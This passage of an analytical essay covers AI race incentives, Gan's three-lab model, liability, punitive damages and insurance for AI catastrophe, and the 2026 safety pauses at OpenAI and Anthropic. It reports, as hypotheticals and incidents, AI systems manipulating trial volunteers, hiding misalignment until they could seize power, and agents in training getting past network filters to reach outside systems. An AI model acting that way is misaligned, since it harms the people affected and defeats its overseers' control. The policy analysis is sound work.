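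However, the $15 billion doesn't depend on how dangerous the system is. If a catastrophe would cost $3,400 trillion, as assumed earlier, an added risk of 1 in 34,000 would cancel the public's whole gain, but the firm would have nearly the same reason to launch. Competition therefore corrects the shortfall only when the added danger is very small.

An executive with little to gain from more money might still accept a large risk for a chance at the centuries of healthy life in Bostrom's figures. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher one.

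Competition also gives firms little reason to pause when Bostrom thinks a pause would be most valuable, just after a company has built a superintelligence. The company would have to hold the system back for months of testing while its rivals caught up.

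## How much of the race comes from rivalry and how much from uncounted harm

A firm may release a risky system because it wants the prize for winning the race, or because it ignores the losses to other people. The relative strength of these motives matters because making firms pay for harm addresses the second but doesn't remove the prize. Gan separates the two in a model of three competing labs, where the only uncounted harm is the danger that each lab creates for its rivals.

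### What another month of delay is worth

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each lab fixes its capability share at the start. At a capability share of 50 percent, which Gan treats as full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Because computing power doubles every six months, halving that share adds only about four months.

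Delay prolongs exposure to each dangerous system, but it also leaves more time to gain safety knowledge before the next one arrives. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each later stage by about 64 percent. The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8 percent and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, so V is about 8.3 percent (the difference is due to rounding). If all three labs took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

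In Gan's main scenario, V shrinks as the labs slow down, because they have already learned much of what protects them. They stop slowing down when another month of delay is no longer worth what they would give up for it.

### What each lab demands before it waits

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. Nobody's odds of winning the prize change, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. Gan sets this cost, r, at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The labs as a group accept another month if

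V ≥ r.

Now let each of N labs choose alone, with the prize handed out by lottery. A lab that waits makes only its own systems safer, and these account for 1/N of the industry's danger. It gains V/N and still pays r, so it waits only if

V ≥ N × r,

which is 0.75 percent for three labs.

Finally, let speed affect who wins the prize. In Gan's contest, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of one third. A lab with probability p of winning loses κp(1 − p) of it for each month it waits. Let π be the prize's share of the industry's total value, which Gan sets at one half. For level labs, p is 1/N, and a month's delay costs each lab κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. The lab therefore waits only if

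V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, each lab loses 2.5 percent through worse odds and 0.25 percent through later profits if it delays by a month. Because each lab counts only a third of V, the delay has to be worth three times the combined 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times what the labs would demand under a common rule.

### Taking away one cause at a time

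Gan then works out how fast the labs would go without the prize, without the uncounted harm, and without either:

| | A month must be worth | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts the danger to its rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
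| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan doesn't report the 37 months, but they follow from the model's formula.)

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. But if the labs first take into account the danger to their rivals, the chance drops to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for 39 percent of the total reduction. Gan also gives the average of these two shares, 65 percent.

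The order in which we count the two causes matters because they multiply each other. Of the 8.25 percent that a racing lab demands, 0.25 is for later profits, 0.5 comes from uncounted harm alone and 2.5 comes from the prize alone. The remaining 5 requires both causes, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. Those 5 points can't be traced to one cause or the other, and averaging the two orders is a convention for dividing them.

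Gan also runs a milder scenario in which full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the prize alone lowers that chance to about 10 percent, removing uncounted harm alone lowers it to about 8 percent, and a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The prize's average share falls to 44 percent, so uncounted harm becomes the larger cause.

### Fewer labs, open findings and lone restraint

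With two labs instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, each puts in all the computing power that safety research doesn't use, and the chance is 81 percent. An extra lab gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab then counts a smaller share of the danger. As in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms mean more danger. Gan assumes here that more labs are no more dangerous in total than fewer labs at the same speed. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows from one to five, but the total risk still rises.

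In Gan's analysis, the race ends if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. They then advance together, so no lab can improve its odds by hurrying. A lab that does more research brings forward the danger and the profits for all of them in equal proportion, so it has the same reasons to slow down as the whole industry. Openness made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but there the teams didn't gain their rivals' know-how. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, because a lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start and secret research brings back part of the race. Foreign competitors can also read the published findings.

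A single lab can also slow down on its own:

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' response | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A limit adopted by one lab alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of what it would achieve if it bound all three, which is not negligible. But when we put the last row into Gan's payoff formula, the lab that slows down loses about a fifth of its expected value, while that of each rival more than doubles because the world has become safer and a competitor has dropped out. Under a common rule, the expected value of all three labs would more than triple, so each lab has a strong interest in such a rule but none in slowing down first.

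In the model, requirements that don't limit speed do less. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, the labs would raise their capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4 percent. The voluntary accord on safety controls that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 wouldn't slow the race in the model either.

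A common rule helps less when time is short. If fear of foreign rivals limited the delay to 12 months, the labs could not get the chance of catastrophe below 47 percent, even by acting together.

### What the results rest on

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers its figures only "for the sake of example". In the same example, the risk is around 40 percent if the government caps the danger from each company. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction and uses this to derive how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The results depend on that speed, which no one has measured. If safety research didn't reduce the risk at all, another month would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

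Gan also chose the strength of the prize, κ, rather than measuring it, using the value that makes racing labs choose a research share of 50 percent. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be for well-informed, selfish labs to race that fast despite that much danger, but it can't establish that the prize is strong. In the milder scenario, a weaker prize is enough, and a year's lead improves a lab's odds by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main scenario. If full speed carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, the labs would choose a research share of at least 50 percent even with no prize.

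That last result suggests that firms may also race because they underestimate the danger. Surveyed AI researchers typically put it at 5 or 10 percent. Gan reasonably replies that the chance should be higher once a full-speed takeoff is under way, but firms act on what they believe. Executives who thought the chance was 10 percent would race even if the true figure were 75 percent, and an observer who assumed they knew the true figure would wrongly conclude that they were racing for a large prize.

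Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, the labs in the model can't respond to each other over time, so they can't threaten to race if another lab does. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. A real lab that moves chips from serving customers to research gives up revenue immediately, which is a reason to go slower.

The common rule in the model serves only the labs, which stop slowing down once another month would cut the hazard by less than 0.25 percent. People alive today would want to keep slowing down well beyond that point. At the death rate given earlier, at most 0.063 percent of the world's population would die because of a month's delay, so a hazard cut about a quarter as large as the labs require would justify it. Waiting also delays income, but that loss closes the gap only if the gains from AI are enormous compared with the value of the lives at risk. The 69-month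 takeoff is therefore probably still too fast for the public, provided that safety research keeps producing results.

Including harm to the public also changes which cause looks more important. In the earlier break-even example, the public loss was about a thousand times what the shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic could lose. A lab that had to count that whole loss would wait a month to cut the hazard by about 0.003 percent, even with the prize still in place. The prize dominates Gan's main scenario partly because the only uncounted harm in it is to two other companies.

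### How long leads last

Gan's results are sensitive to how much a lead is worth. If a lead were worth half as much as Gan assumes, racing labs would put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were worth twice as much, they would go as fast as they could, and the chance would be 81 percent.

Recent leads among the top American firms have been very short. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on the Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Eight points corresponded to about four months of progress at the time, so less than a month separated the three models. In Gan's model, a one-month lead over two rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 35 percent.

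Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Since January 2026 the best of them, mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months for assembling furniture from photos. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for hacking in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

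Rivals may take longer to catch up than some reports suggest. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* cites GLM-5, an "Opus-like" Chinese model that came out within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But on Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower and was about level with a Google model from June 2025, eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions.

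Money may keep the leaders ahead of these followers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That advantage doesn't protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, its closest rivals.

### How fast customers move

Business customers have changed AI suppliers quickly. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks which AI firms its American customers pay. In January 2026, 19.5 percent paid Anthropic and 35.9 percent paid OpenAI (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). By April, Anthropic was ahead by 34.4 to 32.3 percent. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 52 percent of the businesses that used either company used both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.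 Consumers also often use more than one assistant. The 170 people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.8 AI assistants on average, and only 17.6 percent used just one, although the sample was more interested in technology than the general public.

Changes in spending shares can exaggerate how many customers switch companies. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, Anthropic's share of business spending on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, rose from 51 to 61 percent, while OpenAI's fell from 44 to 35 percent, according to Ramp (2026). But OpenAI's share of tokens fell by only 3 percentage points. Its average price dropped by 42 percent over the same weeks, which probably explains most of the shift in spending shares. The token figures also cover only businesses that use one Ramp product.

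A new model can gain users without taking them from a rival. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, but Claude's new version mainly replaced an older Claude, and a Google model gained users without visible loss to competitors. In a growing market, a firm can profit from a better model even if it takes few users from rivals.

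*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 62 to 23 percent between January and July 2026, although traffic to those models nearly tripled. Taboga argues that the leaders still have protection that doesn't depend on having the best model, such as stored conversations, links to customers' software, and contracts that a bank or hospital can rely on. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its near-frontier model Kimi K3 in July 2026, futures tied to OpenAI's shares fell by 5 percent and those tied to Anthropic's by 1.8 percent, while Zhipu AI lost 35 percent of its market value. Other news moved markets on the same days, so these price changes are weak evidence about the effect of the release. They fit the idea that much of the leaders'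 value would survive the loss of a technical lead, which in Gan's terms would mean a smaller prize. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and κ stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe from racing would again be about 49 percent.

Easy switching has two opposite effects on the incentive to hurry. It makes a lead less valuable in the long run, because customers can leave for the next good model. It also lets a firm with a better model win business within weeks, which gives firms a reason to rush each release. Gan's model has only a single prize at the end, so it leaves out this second effect. Cheaper models may weaken both effects. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, expects cheaper models to threaten the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

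Past leads may be a poor guide to the takeoff itself. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thinks the winner will be the lab whose AI does most to speed up the lab's own research, and that this advantage could be decisive. Under Gan's formulas, a small lead could grow in that case, because progress accelerates so much during the 18 months that about a quarter of it happens in the last month. A lab one month ahead near the end would therefore have far more capable systems than its rivals. A firm that expects this has reason to race for a lead of a few weeks, even if its customers have never stayed with one firm for long.

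## Whether liability and insurance can put the loss back on the firm

Making firms pay for the damage they cause would reduce the harm they leave out of their decisions, without anyone having to limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half once each lab took into account the danger to its rivals. Courts already do something similar when they make a careless driver pay for an injury. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the government doesn't need to identify those precautions. This incentive is limited, however, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

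### Why a firm can't pay for a catastrophe

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were only $30,000. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Likewise, a utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

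Suppose an AI firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $10 trillion. Further tests would cost the firm $20 billion and halve the chance of disaster.

| | If the firm could pay in full | If it can pay only $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without the tests | $100 billion | $10 billion |
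| Expected damages with the tests | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| What the firm saves by testing | $50 billion | $5 billion |

The public would gain much more from the tests than they cost, but the firm skips them. If the disaster killed ten million people instead, the firm's expected damages wouldn't change.

Even $1 trillion overstates what a court could collect. Much of an AI company's market value would probably vanish after a disaster, and its engineers are not assets that a court can seize. Shareholders can lose only their shares. In the earlier break-even example, the catastrophe wipes out the firm's value anyway, so a court award would take nothing more from it. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue and no court. Liability therefore matters mainly for disasters that the firm would otherwise survive.

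Shavell found that negligence law, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, can reduce the problem. Suppose the tests cost $8 billion and a court would regard them as proper care. If the firm must pay for every accident, testing reduces its liability by only $5 billion, so it still skips the tests. Under negligence law, testing removes its whole liability of $10 billion, so it runs them. This works only if courts know what proper care is, which is doubtful for frontier AI. Negligence law also gives a careful firm no reason to consider whether it should release the system at all.

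### Damages for a near miss

If nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, courts could award them earlier, when a dangerous system does a smaller harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system is plainly misaligned, and a more patient one might have hidden its misalignment until it could do far more damage. Weil would add punitive damages to the compensation for the injury and base them on the catastrophe that the developer risked.

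*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one victim's punitive award, S:

S = N × (C / T) × (E / A).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, judged by what the developer should have known at the time. C is the victim's own loss, and T is the total loss the developer should have expected from harms it can pay for. E measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the danger of catastrophe, and A is the average of E over all such injuries.

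Suppose the release carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people come to $82,000 trillion, so N is $82 billion. Suppose also that the release had a 10 percent chance of injuring 100 patients, each of whom would lose $2 million. The expected loss, T, is then $20 million. If E equals A, each patient receives

$82 billion × (2 / 20) = $8.2 billion.

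The 100 awards total $820 billion. Since the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening, the developer should have expected to pay $82 billion, which equals the harm it risked. This result depends on using expected injuries for T. The article instead suggests estimating T from the harm actually done, which here is $200 million. The developer would then have expected to pay only $8.2 billion.

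The scheme needs many near misses for every catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 of them, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest award anyone can pay, and that this limit falls in proportion to the number of near misses. If a firm can pay $1 trillion, covering extinction requires 82,000 near misses for each extinction, and the example works because it has 100,000. Weil accepts that liability works poorly against dangers that give no warning, such as a system that behaves well until it can seize power.

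A court would also struggle to establish how close an incident came to catastrophe. Experts disagree widely about the danger from AI, and a tenfold error in N changes each award tenfold. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each type of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Weil also replies that every program to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate of its size. That is true, but a jury would have to calculate damages from the estimate, while a regulator can order more tests based on a rough one.

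Weil isn't very worried about unpredictable juries. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he argues that awards can be quite inaccurate as long as they aren't too high or too low on average, because firms respond to what they expect to pay. This holds only if the firm can afford the largest awards. Suppose the right total is $820 billion and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $1,640 billion. A firm worth $1 trillion would pay only $500 billion on average, so the awards would deter it too little even though they are right on average.

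Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The ratio E / A is meant to discourage this by making awards largest for the injuries most closely tied to the risk of catastrophe. But a developer that prevented every visible injury would still avoid these awards.

Present American law rules out awards on this scale. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a catastrophe that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. In the example, an award of nine times the patients' compensation would be $1.8 billion, not the full $820 billion. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore suggests legislation, which could also set out in advance what firms would owe. Courts have to wait for a case, and AI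 may advance too quickly for that.

### When insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to help prevent it. But judgment-proof firms don't want full insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. A government can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this improves care when insurers can see their customers' precautions but weakens it when they can't.

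*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when the good effect outweighs the bad one. Customers already punish firms for many product faults, so insurers can contribute most where rare disasters would hurt outsiders. They do best when they specialize in one industry, inspect the firms they insure and have few competitors. An insurer with many competitors has less reason to pay for safety research, because its rivals benefit too. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have a particularly good record.

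Insurers also have to recognize a danger before they can price it. Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. In 2020, life insurers coped fairly well with the pandemic, which they had modeled, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses from lockdowns they hadn't foreseen. People have at least described the danger of misaligned AI in advance, but insurers have almost no loss data to price it with.

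Trout finds that frontier AI has many of the problems that insurers could help correct. The companies are racing for market share, and each has too little reason to fund safety research that would benefit its rivals or to protect the industry's shared reputation. Founders also tend to be overconfident. Trout ranks limited assets lower among these problems, and was somewhat surprised to do so. In mid-2025, Trout thought that a $20 billion judgment might bankrupt Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic now takes in almost $20 billion a quarter. But $20 billion is also about the most insurance any company can buy, and the public loss in the break-even example was 170,000 times as large.

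Trout would require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if they didn't. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a rule but didn't fund the research.)

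The premium would be too small to slow developers down. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit for smaller policies. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic takes in each day. A developer that halved its risk might save $100 million a year, far less than it could gain by finishing first. The insurer's power to inspect, set conditions and refuse cover would matter far more. But Trout doesn't want a lack of insurance to halt AI development, so the insurer would be under pressure to provide cover. A mutual that pays at most $2 billion also has no financial reason to reduce losses above that amount.

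### What nuclear insurance can teach

Trout's model is the nuclear industry. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and capped operators' liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. An operator now carries about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides whether to provide any relief beyond that.

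The pool seems to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from the pool's premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This record is encouraging about pricing, but it can't show that insurance made reactors safe, because regulators also set detailed rules. Weil thinks the cap would be a mistake for AI. He argues that a cap suits a law meant mainly to compensate victims, and that regulators know what rules make a reactor safe but have no equivalent rules for frontier AI. Trout replies, in effect, that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond a certain point larger damages barely change how careful a firm is.

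Other proposals would make AI firms pay for each other's accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes one in which other firms would cover the damages that the responsible firm couldn't pay, with riskier firms paying a larger share. That would give each firm a reason to watch its rivals. At best, it would make several times as much money available to victims, but the firm that caused the disaster would still lose no more than it owned.

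*Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* adds catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. It also points out that limiting punitive damages would make AI risks easier to insure, which conflicts with Weil's plan to expand them to make firms more careful.

### What insurers have done so far

Insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risk. In 2025, few policies mentioned it, and brokers expected ordinary liability cover to pay for most of the AI failures seen until then. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favor, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses their policies don't mention. By late 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

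Jergler (2026) reported in August that more insurers were preparing to exclude AI (*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Rosanes (2026) reported that most policies still did not mention AI in September (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Lucas (2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

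Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees insurers' retreat as an obstacle to the use of AI. The retreat could make business customers more demanding, since they would bear more of the losses themselves, but it also means that no insurer is inspecting the developers on their behalf.

Insurers have good reason to avoid the largest risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that its probability can be assessed and that the possible loss is limited. A catastrophe from misaligned AI meets neither condition. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Its insurance had not paid all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

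### Paying before deployment

A firm that pays before it deploys a system can't avoid the payment by going bankrupt or destroying the court. Tan suggests whoever deploys AGI should first deposit money in an account run by someone else, and lose it if the system launches without an independent safety certificate.

In Tan's model, the loss to each player from a catastrophe, D, cancels out of the decision to deploy. The deposit doesn't, because only the player that deploys risks it. If the player that waits gets nothing, the value at which players deploy becomes

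V = (I + p × deposit) / (1 − p),

where I is the cost of deployment and p the chance of catastrophe. For the two players together, deployment is worthwhile only above (I + 2pD) / (1 − p). The two values match when the deposit is 2D, twice the loss to each player.

The 2 is there only because the model has two players. If the catastrophe also harms the public, the deposit has to cover that loss as well. Even without the public's loss, the earlier figures of $20 trillion for D and 10 percent for p give a deposit of $40 trillion, more than eleven times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tan accepts that no company or government could post enough to cover global ruin and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit of $100 billion would help only a little, raising the value at which players deploy from $0.11 trillion to $0.12 trillion. Deployment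 becomes worthwhile for both players only at $4.6 trillion.

Tan's formula assumes that the player loses the deposit only if the system is misaligned. Under the rule Tan describes in words, the player would lose it for any uncertified launch. A deposit of $4 trillion would then be enough, because the loss would be certain. That is still more than the two companies' combined value, and the rule depends on how well inspectors can recognize a safe system.

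### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the player that waits a share of the winner's gains, about 49 percent in the earlier example. A real firm could make this promise much more easily than it could post a deposit, because it would pay only out of its winnings. Evenly matched rivals would give up little by agreeing, but a firm that expected to win would give up a lot. Competition law might forbid the deal, and the loser would need some way to force the owner of a superintelligence to pay.

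One form of prize sharing is a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Tan cites a 2020 proposal for one by O'Keefe and colleagues. Such a clause could spread the benefits of AI widely but do little to slow the race, because the loser would still get nothing. If 49 percent of the prize went to the public instead of the rival, the value at which players deploy would rise only from $0.11 trillion to $0.22 trillion.

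### The law at the end of 2026

In the United States, liability for AI harm rests mainly on state negligence law. An injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the injury. Deciding not to build the system doesn't count as a precaution. According to Weil, a developer that runs the usual tests is therefore unlikely to be liable if its safeguards fail, even if its engineers expected them to fail. Courts could instead treat training frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which would make developers liable for the resulting harm however careful they were.

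Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has stopped developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the system caused the harm on its own. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products under federal law. The RISE Act, introduced the same year, would by contrast protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems.

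European law is moving closer to strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026. People who sue must show that the product was defective, but courts may presume a defect when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. The new directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from a single defect, which the old one allowed at no less than €70 million. Producers can still generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may often be true of misalignment. In 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI.

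## What firms have done when safety and speed conflicted

The law gives AI firms only a weak reason to choose safety over speed, yet some did so in 2026. The four views differ on when to expect a firm to make that choice.

If firms take too much risk because the public bears the loss, we would expect them to act on dangers that could damage the firm itself, such as lawsuits or angry customers, and neglect the rest. If rivalry drives the race, a firm should hold back mainly while it is ahead, and when a rival is level with it, ask for a rule that binds everyone but keep going in the meantime. If shared danger can restrain firms, a frightening incident should slow several of them at about the same time, and one firm's pause should make the next one's more likely. The view that delay does more harm than speed is mostly about what firms ought to do, but it implies that a firm without close rivals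 will hold back useful products too readily.

A short pause that requires little sacrifice is consistent with nearly all of these views. Restraint is more useful for distinguishing between them when a firm gives up a lot, or when it holds back for a long time even though a rival is level or ahead.

### A model kept off the market

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview for general use, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It instead gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

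Anthropic was therefore well ahead in the skill it was worried about, and probably risked few customers by waiting. It waited about two months, then launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have needed the two months to build the safeguards, but a company worried about losing its lead might have chosen the same date. The case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

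### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed work on a model while it had a close rival. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

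Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

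Anthropic didn't join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic did make smaller changes. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached external systems. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and suspended nonessential training. This partly fits the idea that shared danger slows several firms at once, although Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, not to OpenAI's pause.

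OpenAI expected the new safeguards to add about 20 percent to the computing power needed for parts of its training. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing, as Forlini reported. The lost time may have cost far more. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that is level with two rivals loses 2.75 percent of its expected value by waiting a month. At that rate, a two-week halt would cost about 1.3 percent, or some $16 billion for a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The true cost was probably lower, because only part of OpenAI's work stopped and Gan's scenario describes a later, faster stage of the race.

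Even if the pause cost $16 billion, it wouldn't prove that OpenAI was putting the public first. A selfish firm would pay that much if it thought the repairs would lower its own chance of ruin by a little over one percentage point. OpenAI could plausibly have had this motive, since its agents had just broken into another company's servers.

The second pause began after an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network filters on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. An automatic monitor flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It kept ChatGPT and its paid services running. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI abandoned the agent's training run and would start a new one. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to a statement quoted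 in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

The two pauses constrained OpenAI while at least one rival was roughly level with it, which is more than the strictest version of the rivalry view would predict. But together they lasted less than a month, and OpenAI later said the second had set it back competitively. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and proposed shared limits instead.

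The changes that outlasted the pauses may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). It also reviews a model before its own staff may use it and again before release, though these reviews will slow OpenAI down only if it is willing to let a model fail one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

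### The September call for a slower pace

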